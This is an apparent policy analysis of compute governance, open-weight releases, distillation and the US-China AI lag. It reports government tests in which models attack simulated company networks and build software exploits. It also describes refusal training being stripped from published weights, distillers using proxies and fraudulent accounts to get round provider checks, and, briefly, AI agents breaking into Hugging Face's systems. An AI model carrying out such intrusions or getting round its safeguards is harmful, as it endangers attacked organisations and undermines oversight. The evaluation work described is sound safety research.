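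Higher chip prices do little to hold a developer back. A developer that pays double for smuggled chips can afford half as much compute. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 3.9 each year, the developer makes up the difference in about six months. The delay would be longer if it could not buy enough chips at any price.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues argue that the access effect, which spreads existing capabilities, comes with a performance effect, which lets large developers reach new capabilities first. They illustrate this with three groups: large investors, who spend heavily to advance the frontier; secondary actors such as smaller companies, who spend less; and individuals and academics, who can afford very little. They assume that each group's spending stays constant from year to year, that all groups benefit equally from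 new methods, and that each has only the models it trains itself.

Suppose these groups can afford 10^26, 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP, that chip prices do not change, and that *g* is 10. Only the large investor can train a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today. The smaller company can train an equally capable model in two years, and the academic in four. After those two years, the large investor's 10^26 FLOP achieves what would take 10^28 with today's methods, and the investor may have discovered capabilities that nobody has yet.

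In this example, the large investor always has 100 times as much compute as the smaller company, however fast methods improve. But the investor's lead in years depends on *g*. The smaller company is 4.2 years behind if *g* is 3, two years behind if it is 10, and less than 14 months behind if it is 60. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a discovery and its spread the critical period. Faster progress can shorten this period, giving governments less time to prepare, even when the leader's compute advantage stays the same.

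Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This growth widens the gap between leading developers and those who cannot keep up. The leaders may also keep their best methods secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability.

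That paper provides evidence for both effects. At the frontier, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold, so most of the progress came from compute. Better methods mattered most below the frontier, where they reduced the compute needed to reach existing capabilities, including for people who might misuse them.

The performance effect weakens when a task has a ceiling, and Fogelson and colleagues also expect the gap to close on such tasks. For example, programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have improved them very little since.

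If the reply is right, the leaders keep a lead at the frontier, so there is still a case for watching the largest clusters. Even if capabilities near a ceiling, the leaders could use their larger stock of chips to run more copies of a defensive model than an attacker could run of its own model.

The reply does not cover dangers that begin at a fixed level of capability, even if the leaders show restraint. Pilz and colleagues note that if a leading developer built a model, found it uncontrollable and refused to release it, greater efficiency would still let someone else build a similar one later. They conclude that overseeing compute and using AI for defense may both be inadequate if a model lets one person do enormous harm, and that governments may need the power to halt specific areas of research.

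### Would limits on compute slow the research?

Finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. A state might therefore slow the fall in compute requirements by limiting how much compute researchers can use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this possibility against past discoveries.

Barnett listed 36 innovations in pre-training that Meta and DeepSeek had used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. He chose these models because they were among the best open-weight models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail. For each innovation, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used in its experiments and recorded the total speed of the hardware. He then asked how many of the innovations researchers could still have developed under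 various compute caps.

A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A cap of eight H100s, which is about 95 times tighter than the November 2026 limit on rented clusters, would also have ruled out only about half. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although testing some of them took a lot of hardware. Barnett concludes from these counts that only very tight caps would make a dramatic difference. He also thinks US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

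Counting innovations ignores that some mattered more than others. But a cap on research compute would not have prevented the discovery of the transformer, the largest single source of progress in Gundlach and colleagues' account. The transformer's inventors trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight P100s, Nvidia chips from 2016, which together had about a hundredth of the speed of eight H100s. A cap on the size of training runs, however, might have reduced the transformer's value, since its advantage grows with scale.

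The study probably undercounts compute substantially, because papers rarely report failed experiments and developers often have to retest an idea at full scale before they trust it. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, so the caps might block fewer innovations than the count suggests. The study also covers only published work on pre-training.

Caps could become more effective because research is using more compute. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations required grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A cap below those levels could slow research, and it would be 10 to 100 times smaller than the resources used to train frontier models in 2025. It would also cover many university laboratories and small companies. Barnett (2026) argues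 that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research directly to restrain development for more than a few months.

### Longer computation after training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute longer on each problem, which is called inference scaling. Reasoning models do this by working through many intermediate steps before they answer. These operations do not count toward training thresholds because they take place after training.

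The effect on a threshold can be large. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models reached a given score on science and mathematics tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute otherwise needed. A gain of that size would immediately lower the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, a drop that would take about two years of steady progress if *g* were 3.

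Higher running costs offset some of the savings from more efficient training. Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests, but it was more expensive to run because it produced much longer answers.

Large data centres become more valuable when models compute for longer on each problem. If a model takes ten times as long, the same hardware can solve only a tenth as many problems in a day. A company serving millions of users then needs far more chips, and so does a developer that wants thousands of copies of a model to do research. A state that can inspect or disconnect large data centres therefore gains some control over the use of AI as it loses control over training.

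How much this helps depends on how many tasks a harmful project involves. Scher cites a paper in which language models wrote working attacks on software for about $24 per attack. A few such attacks don't require a large data centre, and the cost will fall as models become more efficient. Attacking many thousands of targets at once, or automating AI research, could take enough hardware for a government to notice.

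## What control is left once a model is published or copied?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no state can take them back. States can still set terms before publication, make it harder to run the model on a large scale, and slow the training of its successor, but these measures don't stop someone with a copy and a few chips from running the published model.

### One server is enough

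By Barnett's figures, training a model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. The numbers differ because the developer has to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), whereas a user only has to hold the weights in memory and calculate one answer at a time.

Eight Nvidia H200 chips fit in one server and together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the one-terabyte weights of the largest open-weight models. The chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) is roughly 127,000, about 1% of the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access. Downloading the weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little more than two hours.

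Users need even less hardware if they can wait. As of August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched frontier models' performance within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

Deleting the developer's copy of a model or removing its download page does not affect copies that other people have made. Barnett thinks deletion would be hard to prove even for a model that was never released. Ordinary training spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves earlier versions. Someone could also extract the weights from secure hardware by measuring physical signals such as its power use, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. The authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading further if the developer had shared them with only a small group, but Barnett calls reversing a public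 release "almost impossible".

Publication also weakens the developer's own control. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the weights can often remove this training easily.

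Open weights are useful partly because of this lack of control. A company can run the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular task and count on it not being withdrawn. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires access to the weights.

Publication weakens denial more than it weakens the other four standards, because a state can no longer keep the model's capabilities from anyone with a few chips. Any delay ends on the day of release, although the months before it may still have been useful. Visibility becomes partial, since officials may know who trains large models but not who runs a downloaded copy on a private server. A state can enforce conditions on the developer until release, but afterwards it can enforce them only on users it can identify.

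Governments can restrain the use of a model mainly before it is released. Barnett argues that to restrain the use of a published model, they would have to monitor even small computing clusters, which may be prohibitively difficult.

The best time to act is therefore before release. In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It had found the model very good at discovering and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks gives defenders little time, but only China could easily have required more, except through duties tied to market access, such as the EU's.

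Holding back GLM-5.3 also gave only limited protection. According to Z.ai's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the gains came from post-training. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so another developer could have started from it and tried to make similar improvements without paying for the original training.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

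Researchers measure the capability lag by finding an older closed model with similar test results and comparing release dates. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and reports that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

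Individual scores are much less certain than the average suggests. Epoch AI gives 151.6 points to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher five months earlier. But the confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a closed model released three days after K2.6.

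AISI measured only cyber skills, using two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels of difficulty. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network. The main example, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. Open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind in AISI's 2025 tests, so the lag had shortened.

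The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall (CAISI, 2026). Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 comparable to a closed model from December 2025 in general ability, but to one from February 2026 in cyber skills.

| Source and date | Open-weight models tested | What the tests covered | Lag |
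|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | About 4 months |
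| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests explains some of the spread. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. The post also notes that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because researchers often run Chinese models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse.

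I would plan for open-weight models to lag by four to eight months, and expect that lag to change. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight developers will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had observed.

### The tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their joint results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best closed models.

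The ExploitBench test gives a model known, recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how powerful an attack it can build from each one. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most severe kind of attack lets an intruder run any code on the target. K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average.

In "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulated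 one had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker.

The institutes call the assessment preliminary. K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the scores of other models. The testers also switched off the system-level safeguards on the US models, so the comparison shows what each model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

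TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence. The two governments had learned a lot about the model before its release, but their tests placed no conditions on Moonshot.

### Why the lag in dangerous use may be different

A model can score well on a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* describes an evaluation of GLM-5.3 by the security company Irregular. Researchers examined runs in which the model appeared to have found flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of them, it had used code reconstructed from memory. An attacker facing unfamiliar code could not count on the same success rate.

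Open-weight models may also trail closed models by more on long operations than on short tasks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate evaluations, but the scenarios differed, so the comparison is inexact.

For someone with bad intentions, however, a published model may be useful sooner than its lag behind the best closed models suggests. Those models come with monitoring and safeguards that may prevent a criminal from using their full abilities. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. A criminal needs a model that is good enough and lacks effective safeguards, and the first such model may be an open-weight one.

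Some harmful tasks are also easier than the benchmarks. When a software company fixes a flaw, the published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. A six-month lead at the frontier does not protect users who have not yet received an update.

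The harm also depends on the defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open models can prevent millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. All of these tests concern cyberattacks, so they don't measure the lag in biology or other dangerous fields.

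### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation gives a developer some of a closed model's abilities without its weights. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains a new model to produce similar output. The new model is usually weaker than the original in some areas. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes.

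Anthropic accuses Alibaba of distilling its Claude models by exchanging more than 151 million messages with them in three months, according to 80,000 Hours, which also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes about half the gap between Chinese and American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused China in April 2026 of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concluded in a November report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

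These accusations come from competitors of the Chinese companies and from officials of a rival government. The message count also does not show what Alibaba did with the answers. The Chinese Embassy in Washington has defended Chinese companies in general terms. Its response to a US plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models said that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology and will protect its businesses' "lawful rights and interests", but did not deny that distillation took place.

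The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results on exploit tests. One plausible reason is that American models often refuse to write exploits for the public, which would leave few good examples to copy. But K3 could also be weak at exploits because Moonshot spent less effort on them.

Controls on chips do little to stop distillation because the stronger model runs on its owner's chips, and only text crosses the border. Training on that text takes relatively little computing. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, for a total of about 3 × 10^11. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, so a model using 30 billion weights at a time would need:

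6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP

A cluster just below the limit in the November 2026 rule could do this in about two days, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier. Exchanges ten times as long would take about three weeks. The developer still needs a good base model, which it can either download or train itself using much more compute.

The company that sells access to the stronger model has a better chance of stopping the copying. It can check who its customers are, forbid distillation in its terms of service and close the accounts of customers who break them. It can also hide the model's reasoning or limit how many questions a customer may ask. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes the reasoning harder to extract.

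Determined customers can get around many of these checks. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises the House report's claim that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies, which hide where a request comes from. If a developer splits its questions among thousands of accounts, each may look like an ordinary business account. Stricter checks would catch more of these accounts, but also inconvenience honest customers and drive some to a competitor.

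Sanctions could penalize developers caught distilling models and might deter further attempts, but they cannot remove what a model has already learned. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the United States could impose sanctions on Chinese companies found guilty of intellectual property theft through distillation. A company with large foreign operations, such as Alibaba, would have more to lose than a start-up that sells mainly in China. Zhou found in mid-October that the United States had not put any of the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation.

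### Does publication make compute irrelevant?

A company with millions of customers needs a data centre to serve them, even if it downloaded the model for free. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) links to a report that demand for Kimi K3 was pushing Moonshot's GPUs to their limit.

Computing costs limit large campaigns more than single attacks. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. If each attempt cost as much as GLM-5.2's, a successful attack would cost about $460 on average, which almost any criminal could afford. Successfully attacking 10,000 similar networks would cost about $4.6 million, and a cloud provider might notice a customer using that much computing for attacks. An attacker with private hardware or stolen accounts would be harder to detect,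 and prices will probably fall.

Barnett warns that if a published model could do AI research, simply running it could speed up algorithmic progress, which would lower the compute needed to train later models.

Chip controls can also affect models that have not yet been trained. If they delay an open-weight developer's training, they delay everyone who would have downloaded the result. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States does not allow exports of these chips to China. If DePue is right, the controls have serious gaps, but the companies still depend on hardware that the controls are meant to withhold. DeepSeek plans to reduce its dependence by training its V5 model mainly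 on Huawei chips, with a target date of 2027.

The amount of compute involved limits this argument. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster just below the US limit on remote access could perform that many operations in about seven and a half months, which would be slow for a company trying to keep up with the frontier, but feasible. Chip controls can delay the next published model, and they have more effect on a developer aiming for the frontier than on one content to stay a year behind it.

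### Could the United States restrict Chinese models?

American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The data excludes companies that run models on their own servers. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

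The House report's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers kept buying that equipment after Congress warned against it in 2012, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The comparison probably overstates the cost of waiting, since a company can usually replace a model more easily than a phone network.

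The Trump administration has considered milder measures. One plan would make companies that use Chinese models disclose this on their websites. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, says it runs mostly American models and uses the Chinese ones only through approved US providers. Officials have also discussed cybersecurity warnings, and in 2025 the Commerce Department examined adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

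The government could enforce rules on its own agencies and contractors fairly well, because it controls their access and payments. It could also require American cloud companies and download sites to stop offering certain models. Singh's source at a Chinese laboratory thinks lawmakers might go further and ban downloading or deploying them. Large companies would probably comply, since they have lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect. But officials would rarely find out about an individual running a copy at home, and a US ban would not bind users in other countries.

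Companies can also build Chinese models into products sold under other names, and customers may not know that a product contains one. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own model. A ban would have to define how much further training makes a model American, and inspectors would need a way to recognise the original.

These proposals are better suited to reducing American dependence on China than to preventing misuse. A ban on Chinese models in federal offices would not stop a criminal from using one to attack a hospital. Uren considers the House report vague about the security risks and prefers its proposal to support American open-weight models. That support could win back customers from Chinese developers, but a capable American model would be just as hard to recall after publication. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing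 frontier models for cyber risk reportedly did not cover open models as of August 2026.

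## Does more computing power still produce a lead, and is the lead worth having?

More computing power still produces a lead, but the lead is short for such a large advantage in compute. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that the leading US laboratories had about 16 times as much AI compute as their Chinese rivals. Yet the best Chinese models were only about 6.5 months behind.

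Nor does that lead by itself meet the delay standard, since China might have trailed without the controls.

### How a 16-fold advantage becomes 13 months

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how IFP made its estimate. The 16-fold advantage already counts the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. IFP infers from how capabilities have risen with compute in the past that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that China recovers about half of that lead by distilling American models.

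These figures imply an exchange rate between compute and time. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the US advantage is worth 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. If the advantage is *R*, the expected lead in months is:

L = 3.25 × log₂ R

Distillation recovers 6.5 months, which is equivalent to two doublings of computing power. 80,000 Hours likewise compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

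The exchange rate also implies how fast the frontier advances. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods reaches the leader's current position once growth in compute and better methods have together made up a factor of 16. If that takes 13 months, the combined gain is about 13-fold a year. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so better methods would contribute a factor of about 2.6 a year, slightly below the lowest published estimate for language models and far below the tenfold that Ho considers most likely.

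### What the estimate assumes

The estimate uses a laboratory's compute to gauge how much it spends on improving its models. ServerNews describes the 16-fold figure as compute for training, while ChinaTalk describes it as all AI compute. If ChinaTalk is right and American companies use a larger share of their chips for inference because they have more users to serve, their advantage in training compute is smaller than 16-fold.

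IFP's method also works only if both sides use compute about equally well. ChinaTalk defends this assumption, citing an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that laboratories with little compute have no particular reason to find better methods faster. Laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and can adopt Chinese inventions as soon as a paper describes them.

The estimate for distillation has the thinnest evidence. IFP calibrated it partly on experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes what appears to be one of them. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that a weak model can learn a great deal from a strong one, but it is weak evidence of how many months a whole industry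 gains. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven, with large gains in some skills, especially where a laboratory has no training process of its own.

However, there is good reason to expect some large gains. American developers now spend more than half of their compute on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, up from 5% in early 2024. A follower can copy the successful attempts without spending compute on the failed ones.

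People may also be crediting distillation with progress that followers make in other ways. ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory a few months behind can buy the same specialised training data at a fraction of the original price. It can also learn from published research, gossip and theft.

### How long is the lead?

The observed American lead is uncertain too. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis that found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch's average, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

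The table shows how changing one assumption affects IFP's result. The last column gives the part of the expected lead that distillation, theft, better Chinese methods or other factors would have to explain.

| Change | Lead expected from compute | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| The US advantage is 7-fold | 9 months | 2.6 months |
| Methods improve tenfold a year | 8.5 months | 2 months |
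| A tenfold advantage is worth one to two years | 14 to 29 months | 8 to 22 months |
| The observed lead is 9 months | 13 months | 4 months |

The 7-fold figure comes from Epoch AI data in Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter. The United States received about 72% of the AI computing power supplied between 2022 and June 2026, and China received less than 10%. The figure compares countries rather than their leading laboratories, so it is less direct than IFP's measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the range of one to two years as a rule of thumb.

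The lead predicted from compute is at least eight months in every row. The share that distillation explains is much less certain. If methods improve faster, that share could be less than a third of IFP's estimate.

None of these figures measures the effect of the export controls themselves. A rough estimate can be made from the Council on Foreign Relations' scenario in which the United States sells China three million H200s. The sale would raise China's stock from IFP's figure of 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 7.6 million and reduce the American advantage by a factor of 1.65. At 3.25 months per doubling, the lead would shrink by a little over two months. Withholding those chips therefore causes a modest delay, assuming that the leading laboratories would have received their usual share.

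### Does the remote access rule add six months?

ChinaTalk's November article on the new US rule about rented chips has the figure of six months in its title. Its model measures a delay in compute, not in capability. A six-month delay means China reaches a given amount of compute, in clusters large enough for frontier training, in December instead of June, for example.

Each additional ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops puts China's frontier compute a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. At that rate, stopping somewhat less than 60% of the rented compute would produce a six-month delay. The rule could stop less than that if US officials approve many licences, interpret the exception for recommender systems broadly, or fail to catch intermediaries.

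Rented chips make up about a third of the compute China can use for frontier training. If China lost access to all of them, the American compute advantage would rise from 16-fold to 24-fold, but the lead in capability would probably grow by less. Using IFP's conversion from compute to time, that lead would grow by about two months, or by about one month if China lost 60% of the rented compute.

These calculations use today's stock, but ServerNews reports that IFP expected rented compute to rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, out of a Chinese total of 8.8 million. The calculations also treat China's compute as a single pool, which could badly understate the effect on a laboratory that rents most of its chips.

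### Which Chinese laboratories are most exposed?

An Economist article carried by Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the company would train its Hunyuan models more slowly and update them later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head.

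The Economist expects smaller companies to suffer more. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they are first in line for the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and need to keep producing new models to raise money. A Shanghai investor also worries that engineers will change jobs or leave the country if they have no chips to work with.

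The source of computing power matters as well as the amount. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres. Other Chinese developers use a mixture of Nvidia and domestic hardware, and Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person who knows Moonshot's operations as saying that the company has released a major model every six months but expects that interval to reach 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That could delay Kimi K4 until the middle of 2027. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using theirs.

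Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, an improved version of a smaller existing model. One of Reuters' sources partly blames the delay on better American safeguards against distillation, and says the new rule could push the release into 2027. The delay is therefore poor evidence about the effect of chips alone.

The laboratories' warnings deserve some caution, because a company that is already late has a reason to blame Washington. But Tencent and Alibaba did not reassure their shareholders, even though they had a reason to. There are also early signs from outside the companies. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that bankers are reconsidering a loan to a Singaporean company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use.

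### The case that the controls are weak

A critic can take IFP's numbers as evidence of failure, because the United States has 16 times the compute but leads by only about half a year. The expected lead grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage, so adding another year through compute alone would require raising that advantage from 16-fold to more than 200-fold.

Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories, has argued that closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A 12-month lead fits IFP's estimate if distillation ends completely, but even then a 24-month lead would require a roughly 170-fold advantage in computing power.

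Critics also point to DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for about $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was among those who said the controls had failed, but Nvidia loses sales because of them.

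The $6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 model appears to cover the final training run but not the failed experiments, the staff or the purchase of a cluster. DeepSeek disclosed 2.8 million chip-hours for the model, so the figure works out to about $2 an hour, roughly what it costs to rent a chip. The chips were about as fast as H100s, so DeepSeek did not show what a laboratory can do without good hardware.

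Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2024 paper on compute governance, blames poor enforcement. In the 2025 ChinaTalk essay *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he writes that Chinese companies stockpiled several years' worth of high-bandwidth memory after news of the December 2024 restrictions leaked that July. Nvidia kept selling H20 chips to China for months after officials were warned about them. Heim argues that the controls have still slowed China substantially by imposing costs.

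DeepSeek's example still supports a narrower but useful version of the critics' argument, that a talented laboratory with a moderate number of good chips can come close to the frontier, at least while frontier training doesn't require a much larger cluster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows how much spending has grown since then, with Anthropic alone spending more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

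### Do the controls build a rival industry?

By withholding chips, the United States gives Chinese companies more reason to buy from Huawei or Alibaba's T-Head. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, and Tencent expects to spend much more on Chinese chips in 2027. Huawei has also brought forward the release of its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. If these efforts succeed, the United States will have given up lasting influence over Chinese developers to delay them temporarily.

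DeepSeek's V5, which the company is reportedly training on Huawei chips, is the most important test so far. A good result would show that Chinese hardware can support frontier training, but not that Huawei can make enough chips for everyone. The United States still produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours.

The argument also holds only if China would stop trying to replace American chips once it could buy them. Beijing's decision to hold back purchases of the H200 suggests it would not. Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China was aggressively pursuing semiconductor self-sufficiency. Looser controls might slow this effort by reducing demand for inferior chips, but would be unlikely to end it.

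Blocking distillation creates a similar incentive. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to move ahead. A Chinese laboratory that loses access to American models' answers will progress more slowly at first but may develop stronger methods of its own.

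### What would settle the dispute?

The next year should bring better evidence, because China is losing access to rented chips and to American models' reasoning at about the same time. Anthropic claims that its new measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If compute drives progress and distillation has been hiding its effect, China's lag should grow from about seven months towards 13. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* mentions an estimate of nine months if the crackdown on distillation holds.

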